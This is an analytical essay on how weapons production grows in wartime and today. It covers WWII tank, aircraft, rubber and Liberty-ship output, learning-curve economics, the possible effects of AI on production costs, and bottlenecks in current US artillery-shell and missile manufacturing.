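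The averages are less reliable as descriptions of how production grew. American tank output multiplied by twelve in 1941 and by six in 1942, then rose by less than a fifth in 1943. It fell in 1944 because the army had enough tanks and cut its orders, although the factories could have made more. Moving the window one year later, to 1941–44, lowers the average annual growth factor from 4.47 to 1.6. Soviet output nearly quadrupled in 1942 and then stayed level for a year. In both countries, growth came in one large jump as new and converted plants started up, and wartime growth was not steady in any of these series.

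The multipliers from before the shock are even less reliable. According to Bokel and Clark, the United States made about 1,000 tanks from 1935 to 1940, against nearly 88,000 from 1940 to 1945. When so few tanks were being made, a single extra order could double a year's output, so a pre-war multiplier of 2.57 is weak evidence of how fast the industry would have grown in peacetime. The fighter comparison is more reliable because American companies were already building aircraft in the hundreds.

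The multipliers don't reflect the sacrifices behind the Soviet jump. Steel production fell by more than half between 1940 and 1942 because Germany had occupied the main steel regions. Tank output still rose because the government diverted metal, workers and food from almost everything else, and American deliveries of aluminium, machine tools and trucks filled some of the gaps.

### Rubber, an industry from almost nothing

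Early in 1942 Japan captured the South-East Asian plantations that had supplied about nine-tenths of America's natural rubber. The United States used well over 600,000 tons of rubber a year and made hardly any synthetic rubber. Its synthetic output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to 22,000 in 1942, 230,000 in 1943 and 760,000 in 1944. Denain and Rivière give annual output multipliers of about 1.0 before the shock and 4.65 after it. A multiplier of 4.65 means a hundredfold increase in three years, which is close to the actual increase from 1941 to 1944, when the multiplier averaged 4.5.

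Output again grew unevenly, almost tripling in the first year, rising tenfold in the second and more than tripling in the third. Builders spent most of 1942 putting up plants. In the meantime, the country relied on its stockpile, scrap rubber and petrol rationing, which the government extended nationwide that December, mainly to save tyres.

German firms had been making a similar synthetic rubber since the 1930s, and Standard Oil had acquired American rights to some of the patents. In 1941 the US government contracted for four small plants with a combined capacity of 40,000 tons a year. Within months of Pearl Harbor, it raised the target to more than 800,000 tons. The rubber companies agreed to share patents and use one standard recipe, so each new plant could copy the last. The government spent about $700 million on some fifty plants, which it owned and private companies ran.

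It also avoided depending on a single raw material by making butadiene, the main ingredient, from both petroleum and alcohol. Petroleum was cheaper, but the petroleum plants needed the same scarce equipment as aviation fuel refineries and were finished late. A plan to minimize cost would have left out the alcohol plants, but they were quicker to build and supplied most of the butadiene in 1943.

Even so, Denain and Rivière note that the rubber industry took four years to build. It had nearly unlimited money, a proven process and the highest priority, and it is probably the best historical guide to how long a new heavy industry takes to build when there is nothing suitable to convert.

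### The advantages of 1940

When American mobilisation began in 1940, about 8 million people, nearly 15 per cent of the labour force, were out of work, and factories that had run below capacity for a decade could add a second shift. In 2025 unemployment was a little over 4 per cent, so a government that wanted millions of extra factory workers now would have to take most of them from other jobs. That is possible, but slower and far less popular than hiring the unemployed.

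Foreign buyers had also paid for some of the early expansion. France ordered American fighters in 1938 and financed an extension to the Pratt & Whitney engine factory in 1939, and British orders followed. Lend-Lease, the programme of American aid to the Allies, added more orders from March 1941. Bokel and Clark point out that every new set of contracts enlarged American capacity.

The government also made preparations in the 1930s. From 1938 the army placed "educational orders", small contracts to teach companies how to make complicated weapons. Congress eventually provided about $50 million for these and for related studies and equipment. A shipbuilding programme planned 50 merchant ships a year, and by 1940 the government had doubled that number twice, to 200. In March 1940 Congress let the government accept the three lowest bids on a contract instead of only the lowest, which cost more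 but brought in more suppliers.

General Motors' steering-gear division in Saginaw, which had received an educational order, later won a contract to deliver 280 machine guns by March 1942. By the company's count, it delivered more than 28,000. The educational order cost little and let the division get through the slow early months of learning in peacetime, when delays did no harm.

Weapons were also easier to make in the 1940s. A tank or fighter needed good steel or aluminium, an engine and a lot of careful machining, all of which resembled civilian work. A modern missile also needs a seeker, a solid rocket motor and hardened electronics, which no car plant has the equipment to make. Cheap drones are closer to 1940s weapons in this respect, which is why producers of small attack drones in Ukraine could, as Denain and Rivière found, start in workshops rather than conventional factories.

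Some changes since 1940 should make factories easier to convert. A machine tool that runs from a computer program can switch to a new part in hours if it has the right cutters and fixtures. Engineers can also send a digital model to a second plant without having to redraw the design, as Ford did for the B-24. Nobody has tested how much these changes would speed up the conversion of an entire industry.

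### How long construction takes now

Published building times vary partly because people count different things. Reports of Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, for instance, give either 168 days or eight months. The 168 days are working days, from the construction permit to a finished plant. At five working days a week, that is just under eight months, which nearly matches the eight months that Denain and Rivière count from groundbreaking in January 2019 to trial production. Anyone who mistook the 168 for calendar days would get five and a half months. Ordinary customers in China received their first cars in January 2020, a year after groundbreaking.

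| Project | Start of count | End of count | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Shanghai | groundbreaking | trial cars | 8 months |
| Tesla, Texas | start of construction | first cars | about 17 months |
| Tesla, near Berlin | start of construction | first deliveries | about 22 months |
| Ford, Louisville (refit) | end of old production | plant ready | 8–10 months |
| xAI, Memphis (refit) | start of work | computers running | 4 months |
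| TSMC, Taiwan | groundbreaking | volume production | about 27 months |
| TSMC, Arizona | start of construction | volume production | about 43 months |

Much of the variation in construction time comes from what is being built. Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's AI company xAI in Memphis, came online in 2024 after 122 days, by Musk's count. xAI moved into an empty appliance factory and installed 100,000 finished Nvidia processors, which needed power, cooling and cables. Electricity was the hardest part because the local grid could not supply enough at first. The company brought in mobile gas turbines, which led to a dispute over air-pollution permits. Chip plants take much longer because chipmakers have to install thousands of delicate machines in nearly dust-free rooms, then adjust a process of many hundreds of steps until most of the chips work.

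Ford's assembly plant in Louisville, Kentucky, is an intermediate case. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting the 3-million-square-foot site from petrol to electric vehicles takes eight to ten months. Ford announced the project in August 2025, ended production of the old models that December and promised the first electric pickups for 2027. Customers would wait well over a year from the announcement, even though the building, the workforce and the general kind of product stayed the same.

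Tesla's factories make for a more informative comparison between countries because the company and the product are similar. Tesla took about twice as long to build a factory in Texas as in Shanghai, and even longer near Berlin, though the two later plants also used newer casting methods. In Shanghai, Tesla could copy a production line that already ran in California, crews worked around the clock, the city handled permits quickly, and state banks lent the money. In Germany, Tesla built under a series of provisional permits while local groups objected to its water use and forest clearance. The authorities gave final approval in March 2022, after the factory was built. If they had refused, Tesla would have had to tear it down.

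The chipmaker TSMC has also built more slowly in Arizona than in Taiwan. In 2023 it blamed delays in Arizona on a shortage of workers who knew how to install its equipment, and its chief executive, C. C. Wei, later said that each step there took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, largely because of permits. The average gap is smaller. In a 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey found that chip plants begun between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 736 days in the United States and 654 in Taiwan. But the American average rose to 918 days in the 2010s, probably in part because companies there built fewer plants and had less practice.

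Denain and Rivière estimate that building an ordinary factory takes 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. They estimate that refitting a car plant takes six to ten months, so conversion saves an American company more than a year but a Chinese one almost nothing. In an emergency, a Western government could close some of the gap by waiving permits and paying for night shifts. It could do little about the shortage of experienced crews, because crews learn on the job and China has built far more factories in recent years.

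### Carmakers and missiles in 2026

In 2026 the American government again asked carmakers to help make weapons. The wars in Ukraine and Iran had used up large numbers of Patriot interceptors, which shoot down other missiles, and Lockheed Martin could not make the newest type, the PAC-3 MSE, fast enough. On 6 August Lockheed signed a contract with GM Defense, a General Motors subsidiary, for the missile's housings. The first housings arrived 22 days later, on 28 August, according to a Reuters report, *Lockheed Martin gets first batch of Patriot interceptor parts from General Motors* (Stone, 2026). These parts traditionally take months or years.

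The work had started before August. On 16 June Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with GM Defense and said the two would spend the coming weeks choosing their first projects. The Spokesman-Review's *GM partners with top U.S. defense manufacturer Lockheed Martin* reports that the Pentagon had brought them together and had spoken to the heads of GM and Ford earlier in the year. Counting from the memorandum, the first housings took 73 days. That is still quick, but the task suited a carmaker unusually well. GM used its existing casting and machining equipment and told reporters in June that it planned no further large-scale investment for Lockheed.

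Lockheed Martin's September release described the delivery as the "first batch of initial" housing components, but gave no quantity, monthly rate or date for the first missile with a GM housing. A skilled workshop can make a few good parts by giving each one close attention, but that approach doesn't scale to thousands. Ford completed bombers at Willow Run in 1942, a year and a half before the plant reached its planned rate.

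Lockheed Martin's plan for the missile gives a better idea of how quickly sustained output may grow. In January the company reached a seven-year agreement with the Pentagon to raise annual capacity from about 600 interceptors to 2,000. If that takes all seven years, the average annual multiplier is 1.19, far below even the Soviet tank figure. Lockheed is investing $8 billion to $9 billion in munitions and expects its production and warehouse space for them to grow by almost half. To triple output in that space, it will need to use its floor area more intensively or buy more parts from outside firms such as GM. More housings alone won't be enough, because every missile also needs a seeker and a rocket motor.

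The Pentagon wants to buy millions of drones over the next few years, but most American drone companies are too small to make that many. The Wall Street Journal reported on 24 November that officials had approached GM, Ford and the Canadian parts maker Magna about supplying components to those companies. GM was considering supplying motors, but nobody had signed an agreement, according to NDTV Profit's *Detroit Goes To War?*, a summary of the Journal's report. Ford confirmed the same day that it had held talks about military vehicles and other defence products, according to Reuters (Gomes, 2026, *Ford in talks with the Pentagon to supply military vehicles*).

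At least one car-parts supplier has already made this change on a small scale. The Japanese company Aster, which used to earn most of its revenue from parts for Toyota, now also makes electric motors for Anduril's drones. Defence has grown to 10 per cent of its revenue since it entered the business in 2025, according to *Le Pentagone discuterait avec GM et Ford afin de soutenir la production* in Journal de l'Économie. Drone motors are close to what Aster made before, much as the M5 tank's engines were close to what Cadillac already made.

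The American carmakers' doubts are mainly about money. Margins on small expendable drones are so low that the companies could lose money on them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Pentagon Reportedly Taps GM, Ford To Strengthen Drone Production*. Demand is also uncertain because it depends on budgets that Congress may change. GM hopes to bring in more than $2 billion a year in defence revenue within a few years, but that would be only about 1 per cent of the group's total.

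Detroit's carmakers were just as reluctant in 1941, when cars were selling well, and they converted their existing plants in earnest only after the government banned car production. The Pentagon has not tried anything like that in 2026, and is instead trying to make the business more attractive by combining the services' separate orders into larger contracts. It thinks the market could reach $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

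## How costs and labour fall as output grows

A product that loses money at first may become profitable once a factory has made enough of it, because workers get quicker, engineers remove needless steps, and suppliers deliver fewer bad parts. This could happen with small drones, which carmakers doubt they can make money on. Economists use the term "learning curve" for the way each unit's cost or labour time falls as cumulative output (everything made so far) grows. If making more units causes the fall, a government can make later weapons cheaper and quicker to build by ordering more of them early.

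### The arithmetic of the curve

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the usual form of the curve in 1936:

$$c(Z) = c_1 \times Z^{-b}$$

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> is the cost of the first unit, *Z* is cumulative output and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the unit cost by 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, however many units the factory has already made. Wright's aircraft costs fell by about 20 per cent per doubling, which makes *b* about 0.32.

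Suppose the first drone of a new model takes 1,000 hours of work, and the hours needed per drone fall by 20 per cent each time total output doubles. The second drone takes 800 hours, the fourth 640 and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, 107. The next 20 per cent reduction requires building another 1,024 drones, and the one after that another 2,048.

In the formula, unit cost depends only on cumulative output, so it falls faster when cumulative output grows faster. If cumulative output multiplies by *m* every year, unit cost multiplies by *m*<sup>−*b*</sup>. On a 20 per cent curve, cost halves once cumulative output has grown 8.6-fold. That takes almost ten years at the pre-surge multiplier for American fighters, 1.25, and about two years at the wartime multiplier of 2.8.

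Learning alone can't sustain wartime growth rates, though. Monthly output equals the hours available divided by the hours per unit. If the workforce stays the same size and puts every saved hour into making more units, monthly output is proportional to *t*<sup>*b*/(1−*b*)</sup>, where *t* is the time since production began. On a 20 per cent curve, output grows roughly with the square root of *t*, so output in month 24 would be only about double that in month 6. Faster growth needs more workers, more machines or better methods.

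### Separating experience from time

Costs nearly always fall as cumulative output grows, but this does not prove that making more units lowered the cost. Falling costs may instead have increased output, because cheaper goods sell more. Costs may also fall for outside reasons, such as better machine tools or cheaper materials.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, illustrate the problem with a model from the economist William Nordhaus. It adds a time trend to the learning curve:

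$$c_t = c_0 \times Z_t^{-b} \times e^{-at}$$

Cost now falls at rate *a* even if the factory gains no experience. Demand grows at rate *d* for reasons unrelated to price, and rises by *ε* per cent for each one per cent fall in price. If output grows steadily, a researcher who ignores the time trend and plots cost against cumulative output will measure this exponent instead of the true *b*:

$$b_{\text{apparent}} = \frac{a + bd}{d + a\varepsilon}$$

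Suppose there is no learning, so *b* is zero. If outside progress lowers cost by 5 per cent a year, demand grows by 10 per cent a year, and *ε* equals 1, the apparent exponent is 0.05/0.15, or one-third. The researcher would find Wright's curve, with cost appearing to fall by about 21 per cent per doubling, even though experience had no effect.

Even if price has no effect on demand (*ε* = 0), the apparent exponent is still *b* + *a*/*d*, because steady growth makes experience and time rise together. To separate their effects, a researcher needs an industry where output rises and falls for reasons other than cost.

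During the Second World War, battlefield needs determined most orders, and cost had little influence on who received them. In 1940 American procurement officials had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 they had only three: speed of delivery, saving the best plants for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. Output was very uneven. Ford started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month that September and made far fewer by the following spring, yet the hours per car kept falling.

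Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of American data. The first has monthly labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, including figures from Ford's archive. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, and the third has price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. In the monthly data, they regressed each change in the logarithm of cost on the change in the logarithm of experience, with a constant to capture the time trend. For the 523 products, they used the change between the two dates.

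| Data | Fall per doubling of experience | Fall per month from the time trend | Time trend's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally to falling costs. That is a fair average, but individual results vary a lot. Most of the labour-hours data come from aircraft plants, which were improving unusually fast, and hours per unit can fall because a plant has bought more machines. The contract-price result is fragile because the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend. Products also differed widely, and prices rose for the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, which American firms had been making in quantity long before the war.

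The war may also have driven part of the "outside" trend. A fall of 2.2 per cent a month is far faster than ordinary industrial progress. It probably includes the effects of new machinery, trained workers and other changes that mobilisation brought to many plants at once and would not have arrived when they did without the war.

These estimates suggest that large orders help a government that wants to speed up production, but that the gain depends heavily on the product. Suppose extra orders raise cumulative output eightfold in two years, when it would otherwise have doubled. The two additional doublings cut labour time by a further 26 per cent on the labour-hours estimate, but unit cost by only 7 per cent on the estimate from the 523 products.

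Buying faster also leaves less time for progress outside the factory to lower costs. If a government buys in one year what it would otherwise have bought over four, the factory has the same experience by the last unit. But outside progress lowers costs by 0.4 per cent a month, and the factory has missed three years of it, so that unit costs about 15 per cent more than it would have on the slower schedule. The extra cost may easily be worth paying in a war.

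### Aircraft plants under pressure

The military was indifferent to price, but it still cared which plants could deliver, so its orders were not random. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) showed that American aircraft production lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive than others during the previous twelve months. Because the military had sent orders to plants that were already good, a simple learning curve would overstate the effect of experience.

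Ilzetzki used monthly reports that aircraft makers had to send to the Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 models and give the direct labour hours that went into the last aircraft delivered each month. Those hours include work on parts made elsewhere, so a plant could not appear more productive by outsourcing work. The reports also record floor space and the number of hours in each shift. Ilzetzki treated an aircraft as a new model when its design changed significantly.

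To find orders that did not depend on a plant's own performance, Ilzetzki divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. He then predicted each production line's output from the output of the same type at all other plants. Demand for a type could change for military reasons. In August 1943, for example, 60 of 376 American bombers failed to return from a raid on Germany that went beyond the range of their escorts, and the air force came to insist on fighter escorts. A fighter plant that received more orders as a result did not get them because it had become more efficient. The method would fail if planners had bought more fighters because fighters were becoming cheaper faster than bombers, but the wartime documents Ilzetzki cites point to combat experience and changes of strategy.

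In the 2023 discussion paper, a one per cent increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, rose by a similar amount. The estimate in Ilzetzki's 2021 slides was 0.2 per cent, so the result depends somewhat on data and method. If the larger figure held for big changes, a plant whose orders doubled would need about 59 per cent more labour instead of 100 per cent more.

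Most of the expansion still came from adding workers and buildings. Across the industry, hours worked and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold from January 1942, while the number of aircraft produced grew about 3.5-fold. The efficiency gain looks much larger when output is measured by weight, because aircraft were getting bigger.

Plants that were already short of capacity gained most. When demand rose, labour productivity grew 60 per cent more in plants that had started the war with above-median use of their shifts than in other plants, and total factor productivity grew twice as much. Ilzetzki's published article (2024) keeps this conclusion.

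Reorganising production saves more money at a plant that already runs long hours, because extending those hours further means overtime pay, tired workers and crowded floors, whereas a plant that stands empty at night can meet a new order by adding a shift. In peacetime, plants typically ran for about 60 hours a week, or 35 per cent of the maximum. The median aircraft plant reached 52 per cent at the end of 1942. It then cut back its shifts during 1943 even as output surged, which suggests that better methods were replacing longer hours.

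The most important change was from custom-building each aircraft to assembling standard parts in a fixed sequence. Newspapers and company reports suggest that busy plants were more likely to adopt such methods when their orders grew, although Ilzetzki considers this evidence only suggestive. The evidence on outsourcing is stronger. Constrained plants moved about 10 per cent of their production hours to feeder plants within six months of a rise in demand, while other plants did not outsource more. Absenteeism and resignations also rose less where employees were already working long hours, probably because managers there did more to improve conditions and keep staff.

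Ilzetzki did not assign plants to be busy or slack, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The busy plants were older, for instance, but the gap remained when he allowed for age. His findings suggest that a government could get more improvement from a given order by placing it with an already stretched plant, but it would get the first extra units sooner from a plant with a free shift.

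### What changed in the Liberty shipyards

The best-known evidence for learning comes from the Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels that American yards built by the thousand. At Calship in Los Angeles, one of the largest yards, the first ship took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour, and the last of 336 took 48 days and 474,857 hours. Labour hours per ship fell by about 14 per cent with each doubling of output, a typical learning curve.

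Thompson (1997), in a draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went back to the yard's records and found other explanations for much of the fall. Calship began its first ship while it was still building the yard, so the earliest crews lacked much of the equipment that later crews had. Thompson estimated that low productivity on roughly the first dozen ships might account for half of the improvement that yards recorded during the war.

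Calship also kept buying equipment. The government's first two approvals for the yard, in early 1941, covered only a third of what it eventually invested there. Later money paid for larger prefabrication areas, automatic welding and cranes that could lift bigger sections. Earlier researchers had measured a yard's capital by its number of building berths, which hardly changed, so they attributed the effect of the new equipment to experience.

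Thompson argued that the main investments followed sudden increases in the shipbuilding programme, rather than managers learning from experience which cranes to buy. On 16 January 1942, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships, and the government approved $2.8 million for prefabrication and welding facilities the same day. On his account, the orders raised output per worker mainly because they came with money for equipment. Changes in the size of the workforce and in how fully the yard used its capacity also contributed.

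Shipyards saved some of this time by doing lower-quality work. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, a few of them disastrous. Brittle steel and sharp corners in the hulls contributed, but Thompson also blamed poor supervision and bonuses for fast welding. He found that ships from more productive periods were more likely to crack. Labour hours per ship do not account for these defects.

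The 1997 draft attributed almost none of the gain to learning. Thompson's 2001 article makes the milder claim that estimates of learning change when capital is included, and that yards achieved part of the gain by lowering quality. The objection about capital applies less to the aircraft results, because Ilzetzki measured floor space directly and found nearly the same effect after allowing for investment in equipment.

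Researchers also disagree about whether the gains last once orders fall. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, estimated that the shipyards lost little, and perhaps none, of their experience over time. But Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's bomber plant in Seattle stopped growing when production slowed. Ilzetzki found that extra experience had only a brief effect after he allowed for current output, though he warns that the two are hard to separate. If experience fades, a government that buys weapons in short bursts pays for the same learning several times.

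### Why productivity could fall overall

Alexander Field, an economic historian, thinks the war did American manufacturing more harm than good. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945, or nearly a fifth in total. From 1941 to 1948 it fell by 1.4 per cent a year, leaving it about 9 per cent below its 1941 level. In *The Impact of the Second World War on U.S. Productivity Growth*, Field (2008) had found that productivity in the private economy outside farming grew more slowly in those years but did not fall.

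This decline and the gains inside aircraft plants can both be real. A factory that switches from a product it has made for twenty years to one it has never made loses most of its relevant experience. Suppose that 40 per cent of factory workers leave civilian production, where productivity is 100, for weapons production, where it starts at 40. Average productivity drops to 76. If the weapons plants then double their productivity to 80, the average recovers to 92, which is still below its pre-war level of 100.

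Field also points to idle capacity. In passages from his book quoted in a review on the history website Bunk, he writes that shortages and the hoarding of materials, components and sometimes labour repeatedly left plants idle. A factory waiting for aluminium still counts as capital, and its workers may still be on the payroll. Ilzetzki's method would miss such losses if they affected all aircraft plants equally, because he compares production lines within the same month.

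Ilzetzki says that the American economy was close to full employment at the time of Pearl Harbor, while Field (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization for the Second World War*, denies that it was close to full mobilisation. Both statements can be true if most people had jobs but were still making civilian goods. In that case, much of the later growth in weapons output had to come from workers who switched products, and the loss of experience would be greatest among them.

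Field acknowledges that productivity is especially hard to measure during a war, when the mix of products can change drastically. The measured trend depends on how many refrigerators an economist decides a bomber is worth. The comparison of 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because by 1948 factories were again making roughly what they had made in 1941, so a change in the mix of products can't explain the remaining 9 per cent. A plausible explanation is that manufacturers spent several years getting better at building bombers and tanks, and much of what they learned was of little use for making cars and refrigerators.

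When workers move into weapons production, the economy loses the productivity they had in their previous jobs. A country at war may accept that loss, but a planner who looks only at the falling hours per weapon will overestimate the total gain, because that figure leaves the loss out.

### How AI could change the curve

AI could lower the starting cost *c*<sub>1</sub>, increase the exponent *b*, or speed up the outside trend *a*. Simulating an assembly line before anyone builds it would mainly lower the starting cost. Software that inspects every unit and traces each defect to its cause might increase the exponent, because the factory would learn more from each unit. Better materials or machine tools from AI-assisted research would speed up the outside trend.

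A one-off cut in cost takes full effect immediately, while the savings from a steeper learning curve build up as output grows. If each doubling of cumulative output starts to reduce costs by 25 per cent instead of 20, costs after one doubling are only about 6 per cent lower than they would have been. A one-off cut of 30 per cent at every level of output would save more than the steeper curve until cumulative output had grown about 46-fold since the change. A new drone could reach that point within a year or two, but an established product such as an artillery shell might never do so, because makers have already produced so many.

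The wartime evidence gives some reason to expect mostly one-off gains from AI at first. Aircraft makers improved largely by adopting methods that car companies already used. In Ilzetzki's theoretical model, this switch moves a plant once, from a higher cost curve to a lower one. AI systems that spread known good practice to badly run factories would have a similar effect. To steepen the curve, they would have to keep finding improvements that the factory's own engineers would have missed or found much later. Each improvement would still need a trial on the production line.

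A firm could tell the two apart by introducing an AI system on randomly chosen production lines and comparing them with the rest, while all of them make the same product and receive similar orders. A before-and-after comparison would not be enough. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a one-off gain would put the AI lines on a lower, parallel path, while a steeper curve would widen the gap with each doubling of cumulative output. The test would have to run for several doublings, because ordinary monthly variation could easily hide a difference of 6 per cent. The firm would also need to record new equipment, defects, and the hours worked by engineers and suppliers, or it could repeat the mistakes that Thompson found in studies of the shipyards.

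A flat curve could mean that AI had already lowered a plant's starting cost. Suppose an AI system could pass on everything one plant had learned, so that a second plant started with the equivalent of 1,000 units of experience. On a 20 per cent curve, the second plant's first unit would cost about 11 per cent as much as the original plant's first unit, and its next 1,000 units would lower cost by only another 20 per cent. The second plant would appear to learn slowly because it had started after the steepest fall in cost.

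## Shortages of parts and materials in shell, missile and drone production

Factories get faster with practice only while they have parts. Since 2022, makers of artillery shells, missiles and small drones have all received far larger orders. American shell output has grown by about a quarter a year, while Ukraine's drone output grew about sevenfold in 2024, according to official figures. Much of the difference comes from which parts and materials each product needs and how long suppliers take to provide more of them.

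### Why money cannot remove a shortage at once

The scarcest input limits how many missiles a factory can finish, as with gearboxes in humanoid robots, because one input usually can't replace another. Suppose a missile needs one airframe, one seeker (the sensor that finds the target) and one rocket motor, and suppliers can deliver 2,000 airframes, 900 seekers and 600 motors a year. Motors are then the bottleneck, the input or step that limits the whole chain's output. Doubling the supply of motors would raise output only from 600 missiles to 900, because the seekers would then run out.

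How soon extra money raises output depends on lead time, the time from placing an order to receiving the product. If a new motor plant takes 30 months to build and approve, the maker has about 600 new motors a year until then, however much the government pays. Extra spending in the meantime mostly affects which customer gets them. Managers can increase the supply a little by adding shifts, scrapping fewer parts or drawing on a stockpile. They can also redesign the missile around a different motor, but the new design needs its own tests.

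A buyer who wants *Q*\* missiles a year has to expand every input that falls short of that number. If each missile needs *n*<sub>*i*</sub> units of input *i*, suppliers now deliver *S*<sub>*i*</sub> a year and new capacity takes a time *L*<sub>*i*</sub>, the earliest date at which output can reach the target is:

$$t^* = \max\left\{L_i : \frac{S_i}{n_i} < Q^*\right\}$$

Current production of both motors and seekers is too low for 1,500 missiles a year. If new seeker capacity takes 18 months to build, a buyer who orders both expansions today reaches the target in 30 months. A buyer who expands motor production first and notices the seeker shortage only when the new motors arrive reaches it in 48 months.

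### Sharing out metal in 1942 and 1943

While the supply of an input can't grow, a government has to decide who gets it. American officials had to ration steel, copper and aluminium in 1942. At first they gave urgent contracts priority ratings, and suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. But the military gave top ratings to so many orders that together they required more metal than existed, so officials created even higher ratings. A factory might also receive its steel but not its copper, which left weapons half-finished.

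In the summer of 1942 the War Production Board, which ran the war economy, told large metal users to apply to it directly for metal. The board struggled to process the applications and could not easily tell which weapons a firm's bolts or castings would end up in.

The Controlled Materials Plan, which the banker Ferdinand Eberstadt announced for the board in November 1942, started from the finished weapons instead. The army, the navy and the other agencies that ordered goods worked out how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes needed each quarter. The board compared the total with the expected supply and allotted each agency a fixed amount. An agency that got less than it had asked for had to postpone some of its programmes. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their subcontractors. Mills filled orders backed by these allotments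 first. The board allotted metal directly to the makers of standard goods that went into many weapons, such as bearings.

The plan made it harder to start weapons that nobody could finish. An agency with enough aluminium for 1,000 aircraft but enough copper for only 800 could see the mismatch before production began. But the plan did not increase the supply of metal, and it came late. It started in the spring of 1943 and took full effect that July, and American arms output peaked in November, so most of the growth had come earlier. The plan also did little for factories short of valves or bearings, and the board had to schedule deliveries of such components separately.

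Reducing the military's demands probably helped as much as the new rules. In 1942 the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan calculated that the US economy could not deliver everything the military wanted for 1943, and the military cut its programme from about $93 billion to about $80 billion. Software could now add up the requirements in hours instead of weeks, but the result would still depend on what agencies and contractors said they needed, and each had a reason to exaggerate.

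### American shells

The standard NATO artillery shell, 155 mm in diameter, is simple, but making it involves a long chain of plants. One plant forges and machines the steel body. Another melts the explosive, pours it in and packs the shell. Other suppliers make the fuze and the propellant that drives the shell out of the gun. A briefing for NDIA, an American defence trade association, allows four propellant charges per shell and lists approved makers of the explosive TNT in Poland, Australia and India. Making 100,000 shells a month would take 400,000 propellant charges and, at about 11 kg per shell, some 1,100 tonnes of explosive. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and did not sign a contract for a new plant, in Kentucky, until November 2024.

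Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army was getting 155mm shells at a rate of about 14,000 a month. According to Defense Daily, the rate reached 20,000 in 2023, and the Army was aiming for 70,000 by 2025. Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* gives a higher 2023 rate of more than 28,000, with the Army expecting to reach 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024. In the summer of 2024 the Army announced a rate of 40,000 and a target of 100,000 by the end of 2025. A year later the rate was still 40,000 and the Army had moved the target to mid-2026, as Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*. In March 2026 the rate was 36,000.

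Production grew from 14,000 to 36,000 shells a month in four years, an annual multiplier of about 1.27, which is almost the same as for American fighters before the wartime surge. Lack of money is a poor explanation for the slow growth, because the Army spent $4.5 billion on producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026) in Stars and Stripes. Over roughly the same period, the United States gave away, sold or fired more than 3.6 million shells. At 36,000 a month, replacing them would take over eight years even if the Army fired none.

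The Pentagon's watchdog examined how effectively the military had raised production in the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) lists the inspectors' figures for each of the four plants that forge shell bodies:

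| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Bodies a month in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Ontario | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The inspectors called the metal bodies "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 shells a month, as Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) reports. The bodies do not fully explain output in March, though, because the plants made enough for about 46,000 shells and the Army got only 36,000. Some bodies may have been waiting for explosive, and the Army had also missed its target for filling capacity. (The website Portal Obronny, in *Niemcy górą w wyścigu o amunicję?*, cites a higher figure given to Congress in February, more than 50,000 shells a month. The plant totals make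 the inspectors' number more believable.)

The capacity to fill shells is now growing faster than the supply of shell bodies. A new plant in Arkansas should fill 50,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*, and one that opened in Kansas in April 2026 should fill 12,000. Together with improvements at the old Iowa plant, they should bring the total to 140,000 a month by December 2027, as Altman (2026) reports in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. Without Mesquite, the other three plants that make bodies will supply at most 71,000 a month, so about half of the filling capacity would go unused. The Army now plans to get 20,000 bodies a month from Mesquite and 9,000 from new suppliers by December 2028, which would bring the supply of bodies to 100,000 a month, more than three years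 late. The inspectors doubted this plan because the Army had not explained how Mesquite would start producing.

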